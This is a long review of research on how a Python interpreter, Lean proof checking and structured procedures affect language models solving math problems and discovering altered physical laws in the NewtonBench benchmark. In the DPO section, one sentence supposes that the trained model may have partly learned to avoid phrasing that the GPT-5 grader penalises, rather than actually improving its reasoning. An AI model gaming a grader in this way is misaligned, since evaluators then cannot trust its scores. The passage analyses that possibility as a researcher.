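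How much the missing proof matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone who only needs to know how many squares the lame king can visit has the right number, and o4-mini got far more answers right with Python. A proof matters more when nobody has an answer key, because a reader can't tell a search that covered every important case from one that stopped at n = 39. The study's measures of reasoning cover only correct answers by design, so they can't show how often an incomplete search led to a wrong answer, which is the most harmful outcome.

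### Prompting and preference training

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its output only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other is direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of solutions, one preferred and one rejected. For the preferred solutions, the team used GPT-4.1's own answers to the prompt with the added sentence. They then had the model rewrite a passage of each one so that it relied on program output and skipped steps, without changing any numerical result. The rewritten version became the rejected solution. For each pair, training reduces

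−log σ(β·[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the preferred and rejected solutions, and π₀ stands for the corresponding probabilities under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the preferred solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, and the team used 0.5.

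| GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Missing steps | Preferred over ordinary Python version | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Python | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9% |
| With Python and added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With Python after DPO | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The added sentence helped less than Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest. They report that the win rate rose from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the first figure comes from comparisons with solutions written without Python, and the second from comparisons with the ordinary Python version. A version compared with itself would win about 50% of the time, so the real gain is closer to 3 points. Accuracy fell by 2 points.

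DPO did better on missing steps and preference. Its gain in accuracy was six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and its step score was lower than the ordinary Python version's. The instructions for writing the rejected solutions included suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so the model may have partly learned to avoid wording that GPT-5 marks down.

### What a proof checker certifies

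A proof checker gives a model a different kind of feedback. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software normally does the checking. Mathematicians' most popular program for this is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. The user, or a language model, writes both the statement and its proof as code. A small trusted component, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, contains results the proof can cite.

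In Lean, with Mathlib loaded, the claim about twelfth powers takes one line:

```lean
example : 3987^12 + 4365^12 ≠ 4472^12 := by norm_num
```

The command `norm_num` computes both sides exactly, without a tolerance, and builds a proof for the kernel to check. Lean would reject a proof for the six consecutive integers that relied only on a search up to n = 1,000, because the search would leave every larger n unproved. The proof could succeed if it also included the inequality for n greater than 6.

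The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture linked to the distribution of prime numbers, shows the difference on a larger scale. It predicts that the infinitely many zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. By 2004, computers had confirmed this for the first ten trillion zeros, which was strong evidence but not a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof as 17 million lines of Lean.

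The proof is far too long for anyone to read in the ordinary way, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib, which two independent tools confirmed.
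4. Several separate checking programs accepted the exported proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Compiling alone would not have been enough, because Lean checks whether a proof fits its statement, not whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena Project blog, contains a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will not accept a proof of it. A valid proof of the wrong theorem is harder to notice. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state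 the paper's main theorem.

Lean can also have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, found by the security company Trail of Bits, that allowed a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem. For a very distant position in a text, Lean's definition of a text-slicing function returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. This contradiction was enough to prove anything. The kernel was not at fault, since the proof relied on the result of running compiled code, which Lean listed as an extra assumption among the proof's axioms. The Lean team fixed the bug within five days.

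In *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of 200 graduate-level problems, models that ran Lean code more often tended to solve more of them. The correlation was modest, since GPT-5 did well with few runs and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly with many. This doesn't contradict the finding of Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, who compared solutions by the same model rather than different models. Anthropic reports that Claude also uses partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

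Lean can prove that a force law follows from stated assumptions, but only measurements can test whether a real force obeys it, and Lean can't certify the law from those measurements.

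## Altered laws of physics: the NewtonBench experiment

A language model asked to find a physical law from measurements may already know the law from its training text. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the laws. In one of its simulated worlds, gravity weakens as 1/r^1.5, and in another it depends on the sum of the two masses instead of their product. A model chooses what to measure, reads the results and submits an equation, with or without a Python interpreter. Python more than tripled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and cut that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by a fifth.

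### Twelve laws, 324 tasks

*NewtonBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from twelve laws. They include Newton's law of gravitation, Coulomb's law for electric charges, Hooke's law for springs, radioactive decay and the Bose–Einstein distribution, which gives the average number of photons at a given frequency and temperature. Team members with a background in Physics Olympiads altered an exponent or an operator in each law without adding variables. They then altered the result again to get a harder law, and once more for the hardest. They did this along three separate lines, which gives nine versions of each law and 108 in all. The real law of gravity is G·m₁m₂/r², and its nine replacements are:

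| Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| G·m₁m₂/r^1.5 | G·(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | G·(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| G·m₁/r² | G·m₁/r^2.6 | G·m₁^1.3/r^2.6 |
| G·m₁²m₂²/r² | G·m₁²m₂²·r² | G·(m₁² + m₂²)·r² |

Two of these forces grow with distance, so the laws are not meant to be plausible. They are meant to be impossible to guess.

Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the plain setting, the model chooses the inputs and reads the law's output directly. In a simple system, the law is one of several linked equations. For the speed of sound, the simulator sends a pulse towards a wall at a known distance and returns only the time until the echo arrives, so the model has to calculate the speed from t = 2d/v before it can look for the law that determines it. Complex systems link more equations. The prompt explains the physics of the other equations, so only the altered law is hidden.

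A model gets ten rounds and can request up to 20 measurements in each. The measurements are exact, except in a separate test with noise. At the end, the model submits its law as a Python function.

To check that models couldn't answer from memory, Zheng and colleagues had them guess the laws without any data. On an older test that rearranges textbook formulas, GPT-4.1 got 35% of the answers right. On NewtonBench it got none right, even with a hint that the laws differ from the real ones. For one altered law of gravity it guessed 1/r³, but the right answer was (m₁m₂)²/r^1.5.

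### Two ways to score a law

Symbolic accuracy is the share of tasks in which the submitted equation has the same form as the hidden one, whatever its constants. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which reuses these tasks but limits the number of measurements, counts two equations as a match if they differ only in algebraic arrangement, fitted constants or variable names. Exponents are part of the form, so r^2.02 in place of r² counts as wrong. Because one law can be written in many ways, Zheng and colleagues had another language model compare the equations. It agreed with human judges on 98.3% of 120 test pairs.

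RMSLE, the root mean squared logarithmic error, measures how well the submitted law predicts. The scoring program evaluates it on 5,000 new inputs and computes

RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ (ln(ŷ + 1) − ln(y + 1))² )

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and N the number of inputs. A perfect law scores 0. The logarithm keeps a few very large values from dominating the average, but the added 1 has a side effect. If the true value is 100 and the law predicts 200, the logarithms differ by 0.69. If the true value is 0.01 and the law predicts 0.02, they differ by only 0.01, although both predictions are too large by a factor of two. RMSLE therefore hardly registers errors in small quantities.

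A wrong law can get a near-perfect RMSLE. On the easy versions of radioactive decay, GPT-4.1-mini without Python never found the right form of the law in any of the three settings, yet its RMSLE rounds to 0.0 in all three. The scoring program mostly samples times so short that hardly any atoms have decayed, so almost any decay law predicts roughly the starting number.

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. On the plain sound-speed tasks, Zheng and colleagues also ran PySR, which searches for equations by evolving them and uses no language model. PySR recovered 36% of the laws with an RMSLE of 0.00025. GPT-4.1-mini with Python recovered 75%, about twice as many, but its RMSLE was 0.046, so its predictions were far worse on average.

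Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, found two more gaps in the scoring when they recomputed RMSLE for 576 submissions. The benchmark's program ignores the sign of a prediction, and it skips inputs for which the submitted law returns no number. One submission for the bending of light predicted values at only 770 of 4,259 points and still received a score of 0.957. Symbolic accuracy is a better measure of whether a model found the law, so the rest of this account relies on it.

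### From the first experiment to the final law

Zheng and colleagues print four runs in shortened form. In two of them GPT-4.1 looks for the law G·m₁m₂/r^1.5.

Without Python, the model began with 20 measurements spread over many orders of magnitude. It then sensibly kept both masses at 2 and doubled the distance repeatedly. At distances 4 and 8, the simulator returned forces of 0.00003337 and 0.0000118. After more measurements, the model submitted the ordinary inverse-square law.

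Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to compute precisely, but that explanation is only partly convincing. The two forces differ by a factor of 2.83, whereas under an inverse-square law, doubling the distance would change the force by a factor of 4. Rough division is enough to rule that law out. Precision would have mattered for the next step, recognising 2.83 as 2^1.5.

With Python, GPT-4.1 started from the same guess, the inverse-square law. Its program divided each measured force by the inverse-square prediction and printed the ratios, including 1, 1.414, 3.162 and 31.622. A correct law would have given 1 for every measurement, so the model wrote a second program that tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, much like the grid search in the worked example on exponents. This program printed 1.5, and the model submitted the right law. These two runs are typical. On the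 three easy gravity laws in the plain setting, GPT-4.1 succeeded in none of twelve attempts without Python and in ten of twelve with it.

In the other two runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash works on an altered law of heat, Q = m·c^2.5·ΔT, where the real law has c to the first power. This law isn't in the published list of 108, so the example may come from an earlier version of the benchmark. The task is a simple system, in which the simulator returns three heat flows that the model has to combine to get Q.

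Without Python, Flash calculated Q for nine measurements and found that it was not proportional to c. With the other inputs fixed at 1, Q was about 1 for c = 1, 5.7 for c = 2 and 101,330 for c = 100. Flash calculated log₂ 5.7 = 2.51 and log₁₀₀ 101,330 = 2.503, settled on an exponent of 2.5, checked the law against new measurements and submitted it.

With Python, Flash made five measurements and had a program divide Q by m·c·ΔT. The ratio was 2.76 for one measurement with c = 2 and 1,015 for one with c = 100. Flash then tried ΔT² and c² in turn, but neither gave a constant ratio. It wrote that it had used all its turns, then submitted Q = m·c·ΔT, which the first program's results had ruled out.

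Zheng and colleagues think this run shows how a tool narrows the search to what is easy to program. But the answer could already be worked out from the printed ratios. If the extra factor depends on c alone, the ratio of 1,015 at c = 100 gives an additional exponent of log₁₀₀ 1,015 = 1.503, hence c^2.5. A fit with a free exponent would have found this in one call, so if anything the model did too little fitting. The run is also unusual, because in the published scores for easy heat laws in a simple system, Flash succeeded in all twelve attempts without Python and in eleven of twelve with it.

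### Eleven models with and without Python

The table gives symbolic accuracy over all 324 tasks, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Without Python | With Python | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 |
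| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 |

Access to Python raised the score of every model that scored below 40% without it and lowered the score of every model above 40%. The three models at the top of the table are the only ones that don't write long chains of thought before answering.

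Some of the losses could be due to chance. The standard deviation over the four runs with Python was 2.4 points for GPT-5 and 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the runs without Python vary as much, the difference between two four-run averages has an uncertainty of about 0.7 times the standard deviation, or 1.7 points for GPT-5 and 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's loss is about one and a half times its uncertainty and could easily be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is about twice its uncertainty, which is borderline. By the same calculation, the loss is three times its uncertainty for GPT-5-mini, nearly six times for DeepSeek-R1 and more than ten times for Flash. Four runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but those three losses are probably real.

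Python seems to have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hardest tasks, which combine a hard law with a complex system. Gemini's score rose from 16.7% to 22.2%, while GPT-5's fell from 40.3% to 38.2%.

The average also combines very different gains. Python raised GPT-4.1's score from 7.4% to 34.7% in the plain setting, but only from 3.5% to 5.8% in complex systems. The arithmetic in a complex system is no harder for a program, but the model has to work backwards through several equations before it can fit a law, and write those steps into the code.

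### Exploring and settling

Zheng and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of exploration (trying new hypotheses) and exploitation (refining the best one found so far). A weak model can't do the arithmetic, so Python removes its main obstacle. A strong model can do most of the arithmetic itself and uses Python to fit functions. This quickly produces an equation that is nearly good enough, and the model stops looking for a better one.

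One of three pieces of evidence is an experiment that limited how many Python calls four models could make. The largest change came between allowing no calls and allowing one, when GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse and the weaker models got better.

NewtonBench also counts words in the chains of thought of two models. It treats words and phrases such as "alternatively", "what if" and "however" as signs of exploration, and "confirm", "verify", "calculate", "fit" and "test" as signs of exploitation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, exploration words made up over 82% of the total without code and between 74% and 77% with it. The share stayed about the same for Qwen3-235B, which did better with Python.

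This measure is weak because a model that writes programs will naturally write "calculate", "fit" and "test" more often. If a text has 83 exploration words and 17 exploitation words, adding nine exploitation words lowers the exploration share from 83% to 76%, even if the model considers as many hypotheses as before. Zheng and colleagues themselves call the count a stylistic heuristic.

The third piece is what the code was for. The team sorted about 1,500 programs from each of two models into four purposes.

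| Purpose of the code | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Arithmetic | 46.1% | 17.0% |
| Fitting functions | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 16.2% | 2.4% |

GPT-5-mini mostly used Python for fitting and almost never to test a finished hypothesis. But the table can't show whether the fitting caused the lower scores. A footnote in the paper describes the observations as correlational and suggestive, not causal.

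The published scores for individual laws give the account some further support. Nearly half of GPT-5's small overall loss with Python comes from the hard versions of the speed-of-sound law. With Python, its accuracy on these fell from 100% to 83% in the plain setting, from 100% to 42% in simple systems, and from 92% to 33% in complex ones. Yet its RMSLE with Python still rounds to 0.0, so the wrong laws it proposed predicted almost perfectly.

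One of these laws contains the square root of e^γ, where γ is a property of the gas that the scoring program varies only between 1.3 and 1.7. Over that range, γ^0.75 is proportional to this square root to within 1%. A program that fits a power to every variable would return an exponent near 0.75 with a tiny residual, and the model would have to reject the fit because even that residual is too large for exact measurements. Another of the three hard laws contains ln γ, and the third contains only powers. A model that fitted only powers would therefore recover one law in three, which matches GPT-5's score in complex systems.

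Flash's losses are uneven in a similar way. They average 18 points on five laws that mostly involve sines, exponentials or a difference of two terms (Snell's law, Malus's law for polarised light, radioactive decay, damped oscillation and the Bose–Einstein distribution) and 4 points on the other seven, most of which are largely products of powers. This split may be due to chance, because some pattern like it can be found in any twelve scores, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 don't show it.

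### Other possible causes

The runs with Python differed from those without it in more than the tool.

A model could take only one action per turn, either an experiment, a Python call or the final answer. In Mandve and Fernando's rerun of the benchmark, the limit was ten rounds, not counting a last forced submission. Zheng and colleagues' figures suggest the same limit, since GPT-4.1 with Python averaged up to 10.25 turns on some groups of tasks and never much more. Each Python call would then use up a turn that could have gone to an experiment. Flash took 5.1 turns per task without Python and 8.5 with it, and about 9 on the hard laws, so many of its runs probably ended because it ran out of turns. This can't explain every loss, since GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse with Python even though they averaged only five to six turns.

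All eleven models made fewer measurements when they had Python. Flash went from 23 per task to 14, DeepSeek-R1 from 20 to 13 and GPT-5 from 29 to 25. With fewer measurements, more wrong laws fit the data, which would hurt a strong model. But GPT-4.1 cut its measurements the most, from 81 to 31, and gained 13 points. The extra measurements were apparently of little use to it because it couldn't analyse them.

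Flash wrote 32,000 tokens per task without Python and 18,000 with it. Models given a calculator for school problems also seem to have reasoned less in writing, and their scores fell. In NewtonBench, however, only Flash cut its total so sharply. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about as much with Python as without it, but spread it over more turns. GPT-5, for example, averaged 3,100 tokens per turn instead of 5,900.

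Differences in the prompt may also explain the change. The instructions for runs with Python encouraged the model to use it for any non-trivial mathematics and added rules about calls. They left out a passage on what to do when an experiment returns no valid number, which can happen with altered laws of refraction. The largest change came with the first permitted call, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Zheng and colleagues' own, because allowing that call also brought in the new instructions.

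An experiment could separate these causes if it kept the prompt and the number of experiments the same in both conditions and gave Python calls a separate allowance. It would also include a version in which the tool returns nothing useful, as Zhang and colleagues did with their dummy calculator. The fall in Flash's score is well established, but its cause has yet to be determined. Settling too early on a good fit and running short of turns are both plausible contributors.

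### A measurement error of 0.0001

Real measurements have errors, so Zheng and colleagues repeated the tasks for GPT-5-mini with random noise at four levels (0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1). The smallest level already lowered symbolic accuracy by 12 to 16% compared with exact data, and accuracy kept falling as the noise grew. Symbolic accuracy was just as sensitive to noise with Python as without it, while RMSLE stayed fairly stable.

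It is odd that such a small error does so much damage. If 0.0001 means one part in ten thousand of each reading, two forces measured at distances 1 and 100 still determine the exponent to within about 0.00003, by the formula from the worked example. A least-squares fit would return 1.5000, so arithmetic is no longer an obstacle. If 0.0001 is instead absolute, it exceeds the force between two unit masses one unit apart, which is 0.00007 in these simulations. A model would then need heavier masses or shorter distances to detect the law.

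The strict scoring probably contributes too. A model that uses Python to fit noisy data may get an exponent of 1.497, and it then has to decide for itself whether to round to 1.5. The judge counts 1.497 as a wrong law, although the predictions hardly change, which would explain why RMSLE stayed stable as accuracy fell. Zheng and colleagues tested noise on only this one model and don't report how many of the failures were such near misses.

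### Results from 2026

Mandve and Fernando's small rerun in October 2026 confirms the gain for weak models. They used one altered version of each law in the plain setting, with two attempts per law, so each score is based on 24 attempts. On medium laws, Python raised GPT-4.1-mini from 8.3% to 16.7% and GPT-4.1 from 16.7% to 37.5%. On easy laws, it raised GPT-4.1-mini from 20.8% to 54.2%. The step from 8.3% to 16.7% is only two more successful attempts and would mean little alone, but Python helped in all three comparisons, as it did in the original study. The number of measurements again fell by about half. GPT-4.1-mini's average RMSLE on medium laws got slightly worse with Python, from 2.06 to 2.51, while its symbolic accuracy doubled. Mandve and Fernando also tried a procedure in which the model only partly controls the choice of measurements.

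Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran newer models on all 324 tasks in November 2026. In a plain loop of reasoning and acting, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 46.6%, Gemini-3.7-Flash 37.7% and Muse-Glimmer-30B 66.5%. All three scored 6 to 15 points higher with software that kept a record of hypotheses and evidence. Hard laws in complex systems remained difficult, and in the plain loop the three models solved 3.7%, 7.4% and 12.5% of them.

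These scores don't show steady progress since 2025. Gemini-3.7-Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash in either condition, and none of the three matched GPT-5. The comparison is loose, because Yu and colleagues used a different judge and set-up and tested small or fast models. Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models now available, and Yu and colleagues did not compare runs with and without Python. It is unknown whether a current leading model would still lose points with an interpreter.

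The failure analysis is relevant to what an interpreter can fix. In a quarter of 243 runs by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the model made claims that its own data didn't support, for example by misreading a result. In 17% it searched too narrow a range of hypotheses, and in 16% it recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis, as Flash had done with the heat law. In the plain loop, the models proposed a hypothesis at most 1.2 times per task on average before submitting, so they usually submitted the first law they wrote down.

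## Separating measurement, fitting and the final choice of a law

In a NewtonBench run, one model chooses the measurements, fits equations to them and decides which law to submit, all in the same conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with Python, it could have got worse at any of these jobs, and the comparison by Zheng and colleagues doesn't show which. Several groups have since handed some of the jobs to ordinary software, or measured one job on its own. Their experiments show that the procedure around the interpreter matters a great deal, but none tests whether a better procedure would remove the losses that Zheng and colleagues saw in strong models.

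### A program that picks the measurements

Mandve and Fernando ran 576 trials with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, all on NewtonBench's plain setting with exact measurements. In a quarter of the trials the model worked freely, as in the original benchmark. The rest followed a procedure they call explore-then-commit:

1. A program makes three to five measurements. It starts in the middle of every input's range and then changes one input at a time.
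2. The program estimates how strongly the output depends on each input, fits a power law to the measurements and shows the model the exponents and residuals.
3. The model proposes up to five laws. The program adjusts the scale of each one, drops those that fit badly and takes up to four new measurements at points where the remaining laws disagree. The model can repeat this step or submit a draft, within a limit of eight turns.
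4. A new prompt gives the model the task, all the measurements and any draft, without the earlier conversation. The model writes the final law and can't measure anything more.

The table gives the results on medium laws, with and without Python.

| Model | Python | Procedure | Measurements | RMSLE | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | free | 44.0 | 2.059 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | no | explore-then-commit | 8.8 | 1.167 | 37.5% |
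| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | free | 22.5 | 2.514 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | yes | explore-then-commit | 8.6 | 0.202 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | free | 95.2 | 3.018 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | explore-then-commit | 10.9 | 0.634 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | free | 43.0 | 0.626 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | explore-then-commit | 8.9 | 0.149 | 43.1% |

With Python, the procedure used 62% fewer measurements for GPT-4.1-mini and 79% fewer for GPT-4.1, with reductions for all twelve laws. The average RMSLE fell by factors of about 12 and 4, respectively.

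Symbolic accuracy rose less evenly. GPT-4.1 with Python gained 5.6 points, all from two laws, and tied on the other ten. GPT-4.1-mini with Python scored 54.2% on easy laws under both procedures. Each version of the procedure had only two attempts per law, and none of Mandve and Fernando's four significance tests on the medium laws reached the 5% level.

Part of the saving in measurements comes from the procedure's limit of four new measurements per turn, since a free model could request any number. Mandve and Fernando therefore don't claim that their program chooses better measurements, and they say the most important missing comparison is with a free model under the same limit.

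### Random measurements did about as well

Step 3 came in three versions. Two scored about 2,000 possible inputs by how much the candidate laws disagreed on them, each with a different formula. The third picked inputs at random. With Python, GPT-4.1-mini found 10 of 24 medium laws with each scoring formula and 9 with random inputs. GPT-4.1 found 10 with each formula and 11 with random inputs. The scored versions had a lower average RMSLE (0.115 and 0.118 against 0.213 for GPT-4.1), but they also filtered out badly fitting laws, which the random version did not.

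The clever choice of inputs had little chance to affect the results. All three versions shared the fixed opening measurements of step 1, which average 3.8 across the twelve laws. That is nearly half of the total of 8.6, and it leaves only a little more than one batch of four.

With so few measurements, the data may also be insufficient to determine the law. A model that fails may have proposed poor laws, or sensible ones that the data couldn't distinguish. *NewtonBench* argues that its tasks are solvable, but according to *LLM-IDEA* (2026), that argument assumes a rich enough sample. *LLM-IDEA* introduces a test that keeps one law fixed and changes a single detail of how the model can observe the system. In one setting the data provably can't determine the law, and in the other they can. A model that fails in both settings has a different problem from one that fails only when the data are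 insufficient. Nobody has yet run explore-then-commit on such a test.

### Fits that come with the procedure

The automatic fit in step 2 makes it hard to tell what Python contributed. Take the altered gravity law G·(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5. The program measures the force at r = 3.16 and then at r = 5.62 with the masses unchanged, and the force drops to 42.2% of its first value. The log-ratio formula from the worked example on exponents then gives ln(0.422)/ln(5.62/3.16) = −1.5. Two more measurements, one for each mass, give an exponent of 2 for both masses. The model receives these numbers as text before it has proposed anything, and it only has to write them down as a law.

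In this procedure, a model "without Python" therefore still gets the calculation that it would mostly use Python for. Free models did not get it, with or without Python. This would explain why Python raised GPT-4.1-mini's symbolic accuracy inside the procedure only from 37.5% to 40.3%, or two more successes in 72 attempts. Python still cut the model's average RMSLE from 1.167 to 0.202, probably because the model could use it to determine constants, which symbolic accuracy does not measure. For GPT-4.1, Python still helped on both measures.

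The interpreter also helps more with some laws than others. A power-law fit reveals a product of powers but is misleading for a law with a sine or an exponential. GPT-4.1-mini's gains on medium laws came largely from gravity, magnetic force, heat conduction and heat transfer. Neither model found the altered laws for damped oscillation, polarised light or the Bose–Einstein distribution in any configuration.

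Mandve and Fernando changed several other things at once. The new prompt in step 4 should make it easier for the model to abandon an early idea, but it includes the draft and an instruction to keep that draft unless the measurements contradict it. They didn't run the procedure without the automatic fits or without the new prompt, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also didn't give the same measurements to a conventional equation-search program, which would have shown what the language model adds.

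In the trials, a structured procedure worked better than an unstructured one for these two models. But both models also gained from Python when they worked freely, so the trials can't show that the procedure would have prevented Gemini 2.5 Flash's ten-point loss.

### Laws that fail on part of the inputs

The fall in RMSLE needs checking because NewtonBench skips inputs where a submitted law returns no number. Mandve and Fernando found 14 submissions that failed on some inputs and still got a score, all for the altered law of refraction. These failures probably occur because Snell's law gives the angle as an inverse sine, which has no value when its argument is greater than 1, so a slightly wrong formula can fail over a wide range of angles. The averages leave out another 15 submissions that had no valid score.

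They therefore counted the share of all submissions that gave a number wherever the true law does and had an RMSLE of at most 0.1. On medium laws with Python, 59.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's submissions passed under explore-then-commit, compared with 25.0% for the free model. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 66.7% and 54.2%. Explore-then-commit does improve prediction, though for GPT-4.1 the improvement is smaller than the averages suggest.

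A wrong law can still pass this stricter test. For damped oscillation, the hidden law was √(k/m − b/(2m²)), and one model submitted the textbook formula, √(k/m − (b/2m)²), so it had in effect missed the alteration. The formula's RMSLE was still below 0.001, because the damping term is tiny next to k/m. The two formulas differ by at most about 1.3% over the whole range of test inputs.

### A record of hypotheses and evidence

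Mandve and Fernando's procedure mainly affects measuring and fitting. Yu and colleagues focused on what a model does with the results. In their failure analysis of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, grounding errors are unsupported claims, exploration errors are searches that are too narrow, and cognitive errors occur when the model keeps a hypothesis despite counter-evidence it has recognised. Implementation errors occur when the model has a sound idea but carries it out wrongly, for example by writing a program that crashes or miscopying a formula.

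An interpreter helps most directly with implementation errors, but grounding errors were the largest group of failures, and cognitive errors made up about a quarter.

The EpiCompass software keeps a tree of every law the model has proposed. After each experiment, it runs every law on every measurement so far and marks each measurement as supporting the law, conflicting with it or neutral. The model then assigns each law a degree of belief, and the beliefs add up to 1. EpiCompass also sends the model a short summary that lists unexplained measurements, pairs of laws that no experiment has separated, and inputs that the model has never varied or has tried at only two values. Listing inputs tried at only two values catches the mistake in the worked example, since some power law always fits two readings.

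Whenever the model is about to propose a law, EpiCompass also has it write four candidates and select one based on the evidence. When the model first submits an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree and lets it revise the law, run more experiments or submit the law unchanged.

| Model | Plain loop | Best alternative method | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
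| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 67.0% | 72.1% |

EpiCompass raised symbolic accuracy over all 324 NewtonBench tasks by 5 to 9 points compared with the better of two alternative methods. One only writes four laws and picks one, and the other runs experiments designed to refute the current law. Even with EpiCompass, the three models solved only 11.1%, 17.6% and 16.7% of the tasks with hard laws in complex systems. EpiCompass also helped on a test in which models look for the rate laws of enzyme reactions, although Gemini-3.7-Flash gained only 2.4 points.

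In 243 runs of each kind, cognitive errors fell from 38 runs to 23, grounding errors from 61 to 48 and exploration errors from 41 to 36. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the first drop is about twice its standard error and the other two could easily be chance. This is at least what one would expect from a tool that shows a model conflicting evidence, since a list of unexplained measurements doesn't give the model a new idea.

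### Which part of the record helped

Yu and colleagues removed the components of EpiCompass one at a time, without restoring the earlier ones, and reported scores for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on NewtonBench.

| Version | Plain setting | Simple systems | Complex systems | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 78.4% | 67.9% | 36.4% | 60.9% |
| No belief updates | 82.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
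| Also no final check | 74.1% | 59.3% | 30.6% | 54.6% |
| Also no choice among four laws | 70.4% | 50.9% | 22.2% | 47.8% |

Each removal lowered the overall score, but not the score in every column. Without belief updates, the model did 4 points better in the plain setting and 8.6 points worse in complex systems. Tracking beliefs may help only when there is much to keep track of, although a difference of a few points could be noise. The last row gives an idea of the size of that noise. It appears to be the same set-up as the plain loop, because their scores on the other two benchmarks are identical, but on NewtonBench it scored 47.8% and the plain loop 46.6%.

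Because the removals accumulate, the table doesn't show what any component would do alone. The choice among four laws appears to add the most, 6.8 points, but the simpler method that also writes four laws and picks one gained only 3.3 points over the plain loop. The difference may come from the evidence labels, which show the model how each candidate performs on every past measurement.

Those labels are themselves computed numbers. EpiCompass runs each law on the data and reports its errors, which a model with an interpreter could do in a few lines of code. Yu and colleagues don't state whether their models had an interpreter and didn't compare runs with and without one. Some of the gain attributed to better reasoning about evidence could therefore come from better arithmetic, as with the automatic fits in explore-then-commit. Giving the plain loop the same error figures, without beliefs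 or a tree, would separate the two effects.

### Choosing among finished laws

A model can also consider the right law and then submit a different one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in fourteen models, all with access to Python, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* For part of their test, they collected every law the model had tried in each run and scored it on data the model had never seen. On their scale, the best published formula for a problem scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

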